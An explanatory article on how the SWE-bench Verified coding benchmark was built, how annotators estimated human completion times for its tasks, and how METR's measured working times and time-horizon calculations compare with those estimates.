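# Human completion-time estimates in SWE-bench Verified and what they show about long autonomous work

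## How SWE-bench Verified was built and why its tasks are short

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. Its 500 tasks are real bugs and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and AI developers then routinely reported their scores on it when they launched new models. Each task comes with a human guess at how long an experienced engineer would need to complete it, and about nine in ten of these guesses are under an hour. The guesses were a by-product of quality checks on the tasks. Researchers have since used them to express the ability of AI systems as a length of human work, but what that length means depends first on how the tasks were selected.

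A *time estimate* is an annotator's judgement, made without doing the task, of how long an engineer would need for it. A *measured time* is how long a person took to complete the task under observation. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, according to a fitted curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, converted the time estimates into minutes, compared a few of them with measured times and computed time horizons from the result.

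### The task and its scoring

Most open-source developers keep their code on GitHub, a public website. Anyone can post an *issue* there, which is a written report of a fault in a program or a request for a new feature. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers, the developers responsible for it, review the proposal and may merge it into the project. Each pull request used in this benchmark contains the code that resolves the issue, which OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* calls the *gold patch*, and changes to the project's tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the results.

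To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders take the code as it was before the pull request. An agent (a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code) receives that code and the text of the issue. It does not see the gold patch or the tests, and it cannot ask anyone what the writer of the issue meant. When the agent has finished editing, the evaluator runs two sets of tests on the result. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they show whether the agent has fixed the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the gold patch, so they show whether the agent has broken something else.

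To solve a task, the agent must pass every test in both sets. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one existing function gets no credit.

A score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to the code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. Evaluators also run the tasks in slightly different ways. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the tests itself, describes a simple loop on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, in which the model takes an action, sees the output and takes the next one. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, which contains the human solution. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on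 its machines and scores models on the other 484.

### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They filtered these automatically, keeping only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded candidates that would not install, crashed when run, or had no test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, roughly one pull request in forty.

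These filters make automatic scoring possible, but they already favour small jobs. A reproducible bug is easy to test for because the same few lines of code fail before the repair and work after it, while refactoring that doesn't change the code's behaviour has no such test. Brand and Denain make the general point that requiring merged pull requests that also change the tests favours small, isolated bugs. Each task is also a single pull request, so a job that developers spread over a dozen of them can enter the benchmark only in pieces.

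File counts give some evidence of how strongly the benchmark leans toward short tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also gathered about 19,000 pull requests from 37 other Python projects as training material, and did not require these to change tests. The blog post *SWE-Bench Verified real-world SWE tasks* (2024) counts the files that each solution edits. Half of the solutions in the training material edit more than one file, compared with a quarter in SWE-bench and 14% in SWE-bench Verified. The drop from half to a quarter is hard to interpret because the two collections come from different projects and differ in more than the test requirement. The drop to 14% does not have this problem, since SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified cover the same 12 projects and differ by the human screening.

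### The human screening

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how far its models could work autonomously, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible however skilled the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue's writer reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, using the exact wording developers had settled on in a discussion the agent never sees.

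Working with the SWE-bench team, OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench and hired 93 software developers with Python experience to check them. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and developers had to pass a test based on these before joining. Three developers then reviewed each task independently. They judged, on a scale from 0 to 3, whether the issue was clear enough to work from and whether the tests would accept any reasonable solution, with 2 and 3 meaning a severe fault. They could also flag any other major problem, and they picked one of four ranges, or time buckets, for how long the task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

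For each of the two quality questions, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three annotators' labels, so one annotator could rule out a task even if the other two disagreed. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had unfair tests, with many having both, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. It conceded that the procedure was probably overzealous but accepted this in order to be confident in the remaining tasks.

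The developers disagreed a lot. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured their agreement from the public annotations using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (0.21 elsewhere in the paper) and 0.41 for the fairness of the tests, while the usual minimum for reliable labels is about 0.67. The same researchers agreed no better when they applied OpenAI's criteria to 840 tasks from another collection, so carelessness is probably not the explanation. With this much disagreement, letting the harshest of the three annotators decide will remove many tasks that the other two would have passed.

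OpenAI used the time estimates only after this stage, to choose 500 tasks from the roughly 539 that remained (31.7% of 1,699). It included as many tasks with estimates over an hour as it could, and chose the rest at random from those with shorter estimates.

### How many long tasks the screening removed

OpenAI's announcement mentions 196 tasks of under 15 minutes and 45 of over an hour, which leaves 259 between 15 minutes and an hour. The labels in the released dataset differ from this by two tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, lists 194 tasks under 15 minutes, 261 from 15 minutes to an hour, 42 from one to four hours and 3 over four hours. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives the same four numbers. In both counts, 455 tasks are labeled as taking an hour or less, so the difference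 doesn't affect anything below.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a sister benchmark of JavaScript tasks, also reports the distribution for the full sample of 1,699. The table compares the two distributions to show how screening changed each bucket. The third and fifth columns are calculated from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

| Time bucket | Share of the sample | Tasks in the sample | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Proportion that got in |
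|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 416 | 194 | 47% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 906 | 261 | 29% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 330 | 42 | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 48 | 3 | 6% |

The proportion falls at every step. In the sample, 22.2% of the tasks, about 377, had an estimate of over an hour. Only 45 of these, or 12%, reached the final set. For the shorter tasks, the last column slightly understates how many passed the screening, because OpenAI left out about 39 that had passed when it drew at random. Counting these, 494 of about 1,322 short tasks passed, or 37%, so a short task was about three times as likely to pass as a long one.

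If the screening had removed tasks of all lengths at the same rate, about 120 of the 539 survivors would have been long tasks. OpenAI kept every long survivor it could, so long tasks would then have made up 24% of the final 500. They actually make up 9%. Favoring long tasks in the last step raised their share by less than a percentage point, from 8.3% of the survivors, because so few were left.

The rule about the most severe label partly explains the size of the gap. Suppose the three annotators judge independently, and each finds a severe fault in 28% of the short tasks and 51% of the long ones. Then 37% of short tasks (0.72³) and 12% of long ones (0.49³) would survive all three judgements, which matches the observed rates. Real annotators' judgements are not independent, since they are looking at the same task, but the example shows how a difference of less than two to one between individual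 judgements can become three to one in the set. The rule does not explain why annotators find more fault with long tasks to begin with, because random disagreement would remove the same share of tasks from every bucket.

### Why clear and testable tasks tend to be small

The tests partly explain why the tasks are short. Annotators had to reject a task if its tests relied on details that the issue did not mention, such as the name of a new function or the wording of an error message. A change that takes an engineer half a day is more likely to introduce new names than a repair of a few lines inside an existing function, and the developer's tests will use those names. So the more design a task requires, the more ways another engineer's equally good solution can fail the tests. This is an inference from the criteria, and no one has measured it on the rejected tasks, but it is consistent with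 unfair tests having accounted for more rejections than unclear issues did.

A task that OpenAI gave as an example of a good one is at the other end of the range. It comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue includes a few lines of code that crash and the error message, and the hidden test runs the same expression and checks the answer. An engineer doesn't have to design anything and is unlikely to misunderstand what is required.

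Screening for clarity also favours short tasks. An issue can describe a crash completely in a short paragraph, but a larger piece of work requires more context, such as how the project is organised, what its maintainers prefer and what they agreed on last year. Brand and Denain note that the screening removed loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might well have solved. An annotator who has spent a few hours with a project, and is not allowed to read the discussion under the issue, will find such a task underspecified. That judgement is correct for a fair test, though a maintainer might not have shared it.

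A clear description also lowers the time estimate itself. SWE-bench Multimodal labelled 100 of its own tasks with the same four time buckets, and its annotators afterwards discussed what had swayed them. They had given shorter times when the issue was more detailed or came with code to reproduce the fault. They had also gone by the size of the gold patch. Twelve of the 13 tasks under 15 minutes had solutions of ten changed lines or fewer, while all six tasks over four hours had solutions of 186 lines or more. If OpenAI's annotators reasoned similarly, some of the tasks that the screening removed as unclear had long estimates partly because they were unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to estimate as if any serious ambiguity had already been cleared up, which should weaken this effect, but nobody has shown how well they managed it.

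The tasks that were kept require small code changes, in addition to having short time estimates from annotators. Jimenez and colleagues found that the average SWE-bench solution changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an average of 14.3 lines in 1.25 files for SWE-bench Verified. Solutions are larger for tasks with longer time estimates. Brand and Denain found an average of 5 changed lines in tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 in tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 in tasks of one to four hours.

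Most of the tasks are also bug fixes. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Two papers from 2026 report nearly the same share of bug fixes, 87.0% in *One to More, More to One* (2026) and 86.4% in *RealSWE* (2026), which used a language model to sort the tasks by the text of the issue. The split of the remaining tasks is less certain, because RealSWE classes them all as feature requests and none as refactoring. Both 2026 papers class only about half the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes, as bug fixes.

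The tasks are also concentrated in a few projects. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. These projects suited the benchmark because they are mature, widely used libraries with thorough tests. A long task in SWE-bench Verified is therefore, with few exceptions, a slow repair in a well-maintained library. None of the tasks involves building something new from scratch, which is a different kind of long work.

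### What the screening was for

OpenAI's aim was to remove tasks that an able engineer could fail through no fault of their own, not to make the benchmark easier, and there is decent evidence that the screening achieved this. OpenAI reasoned that if the new set only had a larger share of easy tasks, agents' overall score would rise but their success rate on tasks with the same time estimate would not. OpenAI saw this pattern in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that Jimenez and colleagues had chosen to be more self-contained. But in SWE-bench Verified, success rose among tasks with the same time estimate, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been removed from each time range.

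With the best scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Of the four time buckets, only the shortest gained in share, from 24.5% to 38.8%. Even if every task GPT-4o solved was in that bucket and its success rate there stayed the same, the change in mix alone would have raised its score to only about 25% (16 × 38.8 ÷ 24.5). The most obvious explanation for the other eight points is the removal of impossible tasks. But the buckets are wide, so the screening could also have favoured smaller tasks within each one, which would look the same in these figures.

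The evidence is weaker for long tasks. OpenAI says that the effect is clearest in the two easiest buckets, which hold most of the tasks. The upper two buckets have only 42 and 3 tasks, too few to show it as clearly. The two findings do not conflict. The screening can have removed unfair tasks from every bucket, as intended, and still have removed a far larger share of the long ones, because long tasks are harder to specify in a paragraph and to check with tests written for someone else's solution. A benchmark that requires clear specifications and fair tests will therefore have few long tasks, even when its makers try hard to keep them.

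### Rise and retirement

When Jimenez and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of it. When SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2%, and by late December the top entry on the public leaderboard had reached 55%. In February 2026, with the best score at 80.9%, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised others to do the same, because an audit had found many faulty tests among the tasks that models still failed and because models had evidently seen some of the solutions in training. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 97.0%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room left to rise.

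## What the annotators were asked to estimate

The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified come from one question on OpenAI's annotation form. OpenAI asked annotators how long an experienced software engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the codebase would need to understand the problem in the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code. Annotators chose a time bucket and explained their choice in writing.

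The estimated time therefore starts when a prepared engineer opens the issue and ends when the code is written. OpenAI's announcement describes it more briefly as the time a developer would need to "decide upon and implement the solution". This leaves out understanding the problem, so the form is the better guide to what the annotators had in mind.

### What the estimate leaves out

For short tasks, the largest omission is the time spent learning the codebase. If an engineer spends three hours getting to know sympy and then fixes a bug in ten minutes, the bug belongs in the under-15-minute bucket, even though the first fix took more than three hours in total. About nine in ten of the estimates are under an hour, so a few hours of preparation usually take longer than the task itself. Leaving out this time is fair if the engineer goes on to fix twenty more bugs in the same project, because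 the preparation serves all of them, but someone who fixes only one bug spends all of that time on a single fix.

A few hours may also be too little time to get to know a project. When Oliva and colleagues applied OpenAI's quality criteria to other projects, their annotators often needed up to two hours to get familiar with a new one, just to judge its issues and tests. They concluded that knowing a project well takes far more effort than that.

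The question also covers only the code for the solution. *SWE-bench Multimodal* reused the question and explicitly told annotators to ignore time spent writing or changing tests. OpenAI's form has no such instruction, so a few annotators may have included time for tests, but the plain reading excludes it, along with time for review and revision. METR (2025) reviewed 15 changes written by an AI agent and estimated that those that passed the human-written tests needed another 26 minutes of human work, on average, before a project could merge them. An engineer's own code might need less, but 26 minutes is more than the whole estimate for a task in the shortest bucket.

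The estimates also exclude time spent on failed attempts. OpenAI cautioned in its announcement that the figures assume an engineer who can find the solution, and that it would expect a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. Suppose four out of five engineers fix a bug in 40 minutes each and the fifth gives up after three hours. The right answer to OpenAI's question is 40 minutes, but the five engineers spent 340 minutes in total, or 85 minutes per successful fix. The gap grows with the share of engineers who fail, and OpenAI did not measure that share.

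### One bug and four ways to time it

OpenAI showed a bug from sympy as an example of a good task. The function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because it uses the variable kern before giving it a value. The estimate covers only the time an engineer who knows the project a little would need to run the expression, read the function to find out why kern has no value at that point, and change the code so that the function returns the right expression.

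OpenAI's announcement includes annotators' comments on how clear this issue is and how fair its test is, but not the time bucket they chose, which is in the separate release of the full annotations. Brand and Denain describe a sympy task that the annotators put under 15 minutes. The issue was easy to follow even for someone who did not know sympy well, and it suggested a fix. The developers' final change differed slightly from that suggestion and affected five lines.

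The measured time for the kernS bug would depend on who did the work. Someone new to sympy would spend part of it working out what kernS is for. They might first try a change that stops the crash but returns the wrong expression, which the hidden test would reject, and they would probably run the existing tests before finishing. The measured time would include all of this. When METR timed people on a few of the benchmark's tasks, some took much longer than the bucket's upper limit.

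A maintainer's time would also differ. The developer who wrote kernS might recognise the cause from the error message alone and have the code ready before a newcomer had found the right file. But they would normally also write a test and answer a reviewer's questions, so the whole job could still take longer than the estimate.

The calendar time from the report to the fix has little to do with how long the work takes. It is mostly spent waiting for someone to take up the issue and for someone else to review the change. A ten-minute repair can take a month to reach users if nobody thinks it is urgent. The dataset's labels are not estimates of how long a project took to close an issue, or of how long a new employee would need in the first week.

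### Estimating with the solution in view

The annotators had more information than an engineer attempting one of these tasks, who has only the issue and the code. OpenAI told them to start by opening the original pull request and familiarising themselves with it and the relevant code. They then read the issue, judged its clarity, studied the gold patch and the tests, and judged the tests. They answered the question about time after all these steps, and could go back to the patches while doing so.

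Reading the gold patch before estimating can introduce hindsight bias. With some bugs, the wrong result appears far from its cause, and an engineer may search for an hour and then change one line. An annotator who has read the patch already knows where the fault is and has to imagine the search, so estimates are most likely to be too short for tasks where the fault is hard to find and the fix is small. Hindsight would have little effect on the kernS estimate, because the error message points almost directly at the faulty line.

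Annotators can make some allowance for having seen the solution. Those who labelled SWE-bench Multimodal also had the gold patch, and they noticed that a small change can take a while if it has to be precise and the engineer needs a lot of context to find the right place. Seeing the solution can also improve an estimate, since someone who reads only the issue may imagine a simpler repair than the code needs. So estimates made after seeing the solution are probably too low, but this isn't certain. OpenAI could have measured the effect by asking a second group to estimate from the issue alone, but it reported no such comparison.

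Annotators could also leave some of the work out of their estimates. If an issue had been too ambiguous to solve, they could assume that someone had since clarified the high-level requirements, so the engineer knew what to build and only had to work out how. This could exclude much of the work in the scikit-learn task with the ignored "copy" setting, where there was little left to code once the developers had agreed on their warning. An annotator who followed the instruction would have estimated the time for the coding but not for the discussion.

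This hardly affects the final 500 tasks, because the screening removed the severely unclear issues. The full sample of 1,699 still includes them, and the estimates for those tasks are for a clearer task than the one the developers originally faced. The full sample therefore probably contained even more long tasks than its labels indicate.

In its announcement, OpenAI goes further than the form and says the estimates assume that the task has no serious problems of any kind. But OpenAI found in its 2026 audit that some faulty tests had got through the screening. For a task with such a test, the estimate is at best the time needed to write a correct solution, which may still fail the test.

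### Wide ranges with a size attached

For each bucket, OpenAI gave an example of the kind of work it meant. The table lists these examples with the average number of changed lines that Brand and Denain found in each bucket. They give no average for the longest bucket, which has only three tasks.

| Time bucket | OpenAI's example | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding some assertions to a function | 5 |
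| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs a bit of thought | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Substantially rewriting a function, or editing several files | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | A very esoteric issue that needs a lot of research, with over 100 changed lines | – |

The buckets are wide. The two middle ones each have an upper limit four times the lower, so a 16-minute task and a 55-minute task get the same label. More than half of the benchmark's tasks are in the bucket from 15 minutes to an hour. The top bucket has no upper limit, so annotators had to give a task they expected to take a week the same label as one they expected to take five hours. Wide buckets make it easier to choose the right one, because a moderately wrong estimate often still falls inside it. But near a boundary, a trivial difference of opinion is enough to change the label. For example, two annotators who expect a task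 to take 14 and 16 minutes choose different buckets.

Brand and Denain observe that the estimates correlate well with the amount of code in the gold patch. This does little to confirm the estimates, because the annotators had just studied the gold patch, and every one of OpenAI's examples includes some description of the size of the change. Someone with no idea how long programming takes could have produced the same correlation by matching each patch to the nearest example.

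The annotators of SWE-bench Multimodal, who worked with the same four examples, also relied on the size of the gold patch, but they considered more than the number of lines. They put one task with 163 changed lines under 15 minutes because most of the change was an update to an automatically generated file. They usually considered a longer edit in basic JavaScript simpler than a shorter one that relied on many other parts of the codebase. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which collected similar tasks in several programming languages and used the same buckets, argues that time sorts tasks by difficulty better than superficial measures such as the number of files.

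That may well be right, and it would make the labels useful for ranking tasks. But a time horizon is measured in minutes, so the estimates also need to be accurate in absolute terms. If the annotators had ranked all 500 tasks correctly but estimated each one at half its real length, the correlation with lines changed would be the same, and every horizon calculated from the estimates would be half as long as it should be. Detecting such an error requires timing people as they do the tasks.

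### How much effort went into each estimate, and how far annotators agreed

Oliva and colleagues estimate that labeling the 1,699 tasks took about 2,265 hours. Nobody recorded the hours, so they calculated the total by assuming that three annotators and a moderator, who settled disagreements, each spent 20 minutes per task. Dividing the total among only the three annotators gives about 27 minutes each, which is higher than the assumed 20 because the total includes the moderator's time.

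Both the 20 minutes and the count of four people are doubtful. Oliva and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement for the 20 minutes, but the figure isn't in the text as updated in February 2025. That text describes three annotators and a fixed rule for combining their quality labels, and doesn't mention a moderator, who would be the fourth person. With three people, the same formula gives 1,699 hours.

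Their own labelling is a better guide. It typically took 20 to 40 minutes per task, and the 882 hours they spent on 840 tasks with two annotators each average about 32 minutes per person per task, possibly including meetings. They answered only the two quality questions, whereas OpenAI's annotators also had to estimate the time, write explanations and rate their confidence in their answers as a whole. Half an hour per task is therefore a plausible guess for each OpenAI annotator too, with at most a few minutes spent on the time estimate. Reviewing a task in the upper two buckets would then have taken less time than the annotator estimated for the work itself.

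It is harder to establish how well the three annotators agreed about time. OpenAI released all its annotations, but its announcement gave no figure for agreement on the time estimates. Oliva and colleagues used the annotations and found low agreement on the two quality questions, but left the time estimates out of their paper because those estimates did not affect which tasks were filtered out.

The closest published figure comes from SWE-bench Multimodal, where three annotators labelled 100 tasks and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. On this measure too, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.78 is high. It is far above the values for OpenAI's quality questions, which suggests that people agree more easily on a time bucket than on whether an issue is clear. But the three annotators were authors of the paper and shared an idea of the task, so OpenAI's 93 contractors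 may have agreed less. And if all three relied on the size of the same gold patch, they would tend to agree even where size is a poor guide to time.

It is also unclear how OpenAI combined three annotators' time estimates into one label. Its announcement says that OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels for the quality questions, but gives no rule for time. SWE-bench Multimodal used the bucket that at least two annotators chose, or the middle one if all three differed. If the three annotators each picked a different one of the three shortest buckets, the middle estimate would be 15 minutes to 1 hour, while the longest would be 1 to 4 hours. Always using the longest estimate would push the labels upwards and offset some of the effect of hindsight.

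The individual answers are public, so researchers could check whether results based on the time estimates depend on the tasks that the annotators disagreed about. One way would be to keep only the tasks on which all three annotators chose the same bucket. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) did this with the quality labels because manual annotations may contain errors, and two of its authors then reviewed the remaining tasks again.

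## How the estimates compare with measured working times

METR checked the time estimates by paying people to do six of the benchmark's tasks and timing them. These *baseliners*, as METR calls them, are skilled professionals, usually contractors who are new to the code. An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the results. Four of the tasks had estimates of under 15 minutes, and the baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had estimates of 1 to 4 hours, and each took between two and three hours. METR mentions seven attempts but gives only these six times and does not explain what happened in the seventh.

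Three of the four short tasks took longer than their estimated range, the slowest more than five times its upper limit, while both long tasks stayed within theirs. Comparing the estimates with its contractors' working times, METR concluded that the annotators had underestimated the easiest tasks more than the others.

To measure the difference, METR gave each bucket a typical length, 3.9 minutes for the shortest and 120 minutes for 1 to 4 hours. It averaged the four measured times in the shortest bucket with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. That average is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the typical length. The average for the two tasks in the 1 to 4 hour bucket is 131.6 minutes, only 10% above that bucket's typical length.

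The factor of eight depends heavily on the 3.9-minute figure, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes. The annotators only chose a bucket, so nobody knows where in it they would have placed each task. If they were typically thinking of 10 minutes, the factor would be about three.

### What four timings can settle

METR timed 4 of the 194 tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes and 2 of the 42 estimated to take 1 to 4 hours. It timed none of the 261 tasks estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour, which make up more than half of the benchmark, and none of the 3 estimated to take over 4 hours.

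Even for the shortest bucket, the average is very uncertain, because METR's four times range from 8 to 84 minutes. Their natural logarithms have a mean of 3.49 and a standard deviation of 1.07, which gives a standard error of 0.54. With only four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, or a factor of 5.5 in minutes. The interval calculated from these four times therefore puts the geometric mean for the whole bucket between about 6 minutes and 3 hours.

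The low end of this interval, 6 minutes, is above the 3.9 minutes that METR used, so METR's figure is probably too low for people like its baseliners. But 6 minutes is also well inside the bucket, so the annotators could still be right about the typical task. Three of the four timed tasks overran, which is compatible with an overrun rate anywhere from 19% to 99% across the bucket.

If times in the whole bucket vary as much as these four, timing about 30 tasks would give the geometric mean to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The four tasks took 46 minutes on average, so 30 would take only about 23 hours of work.

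Brand and Denain also consider the sample, about 1% of the benchmark, too small for strong conclusions. They add that METR does not specify how familiar its engineers were with the projects. In its paper, METR calls them contract baseliners and warns that its typical lengths are probably too short for someone without context, but it does not report whether they had spent time with the code beforehand. This matters because OpenAI asked its annotators to estimate how long the work would take an engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the code.

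### What a newcomer has to learn first

METR defines *context* as information that experienced employees use for a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs in the project and know which file to open and whether the other maintainers would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Someone with this knowledge is a high-context worker, while a skilled contractor seeing the code for the first time is a low-context worker.

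Differences in how well people know a project could explain METR's results even if the annotators made no mistakes. Suppose a newcomer needs half an hour to find their way around the project. A task correctly estimated at 4 minutes for an engineer who already knows the project would then take the newcomer 34 minutes, more than eight times as long. A task correctly estimated at two hours would take two and a half hours, only a quarter longer. These ratios are close to what METR measured.

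The 8-minute attempt shows that the extra time can't be half an hour for every task. It presumably depends on how much of the project an engineer has to understand before changing anything. Some bugs come with an error message that points to the faulty line, and a newcomer can fix those almost as fast as anyone.

Baseliners also spend some of their time on things other than the code. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts at tasks from its own collection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR had designed its tasks to need little context, but baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. If the attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks went similarly, baseliners spent several minutes of each on things that the annotators had no reason to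 include in their estimates.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR has more direct evidence about context from one of its own code repositories. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers took five recent issues that METR staff had resolved in their normal work, and split one into two because it contained two unrelated jobs. They recorded how long the maintainers had taken and paid outside baseliners to attempt the same issues. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, on these issues.

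Maintainers then reviewed the results by hand as if they were pull requests. They scored code 1 if they could merge it as is, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The table shows the times, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
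|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, first part | 235 | – | – | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 19 | 88 |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range comes from only four contractor attempts, one of them on a slightly different version of the task. The contractor's work on issue 8 still did not meet the reviewers' standard after 113 minutes, so the true ratio for that issue is higher.

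Issue 1 consisted mainly of the error message from a step in a data-processing pipeline that crashed because a file or folder did not exist. Issue 8 was a one-sentence report that hierarchical bootstrapping, a statistical procedure that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did not reweight the runs. A maintainer who had worked on that analysis could act on the sentence immediately, but an outsider first had to find out what it meant. METR reports that baseliners had questions such as what DVC was (a tool for managing data pipelines) and what bootstrapping was again.

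The differences in the last column vary less than the ratios, which differ by more than a factor of three. Contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This would make sense if a newcomer first spends a roughly fixed time learning the code and then works at about a maintainer's speed. The data fit a fixed addition better than a constant multiple, but four issues are too few to establish a rule, and the issue that would have tested it best, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time.

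If learning unfamiliar code added more than an hour to each task, that would be enough to explain all of METR's overruns on SWE-bench Verified. But two of the four short tasks took less than half an hour, so it must have added less time to those. Newcomers probably had less to learn in the benchmark than in METR's own analysis code, because the benchmark's libraries are popular and its issues had been screened for clarity.

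### Whose time to read the benchmark in

The models' results on these issues are hard to explain by maintainer time. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, was the easiest for the maintainers and took them less than five minutes. METR ran the three models on it about 30 times, and no attempt succeeded. GPT-4o's average score of 0.02 over 12 runs corresponds to a single run that scored 0.25.

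On METR's own collection of tasks, o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, so it should have done well on jobs much shorter than that. Maintainers had finished five of the six jobs in 20 minutes or less, but o1 scored zero on every attempt at three of those five. Its average score of 0.43 on the four jobs with a contractor time is consistent with those times, which ranged from 69 to 113 minutes. They are longer than o1's horizon, so one would expect it to fail more often than not. METR likewise found that success rates were reasonably consistent with contractor times.

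A simple explanation is that a model starts each task as a newcomer, with no memory of staff discussions or earlier bugs in the project. Another newcomer's time is therefore a better measure of how hard the task is for it. In addition, METR calculated o1's time horizon from tasks that it had timed with low-context people, so the prediction should work best for other tasks timed the same way.

But METR also observed that the contractors often struggled because they did not know the tools, while the models knew the tools well but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. If so, contractor time matches the models' success partly by coincidence, because two different weaknesses have similar effects on these few issues. The match could disappear as models get better at finding their way around a codebase.

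Another experiment in the same paper shows that changes to a task can make it slower for humans but easier for a model. METR took a task that required finding a fact in a collection of research documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the instructions less specific about where to look. Baseliners needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer instructions, it searched more broadly.

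The result is also difficult to apply to SWE-bench Verified because METR chose issues that the models could not have seen in training. The benchmark's projects are public and famous, and Brand and Denain think models have probably learned the projects' architecture, style conventions and even specific issues. A model working on Django may therefore have some of the context that a contractor lacks, though not in the same form as a maintainer. Contractor time would then overstate how hard the task is for the model.

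METR now recommends reading its task lengths as the time needed by someone with little context. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a new hire or freelance contractor could complete a two-hour task in two hours, and an expert would probably need less in their daily work. METR's paper describes the SWE-bench Verified estimates as meant to represent the time of a high-context maintainer, but OpenAI's form asked about an engineer with only a few hours of preparation, whose familiarity with the code is somewhere between the contractor's and the maintainer's. Half an hour in the benchmark's labels therefore represents a different amount of work from half an hour in METR's tasks, and a comparison of time horizons from the two sources has to allow for this.

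METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR expects them to be much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their skill shortens the measured times, while their lack of context lengthens them. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, since skill can't fully make up for not knowing where to look when making a small repair in an unfamiliar library.

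### How well developers predict their own work

The annotators estimated how long an imaginary engineer would take. Developers who predict their own work on code they know well have an easier task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR experiment that shows how accurate such predictions are. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each issue. The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average.

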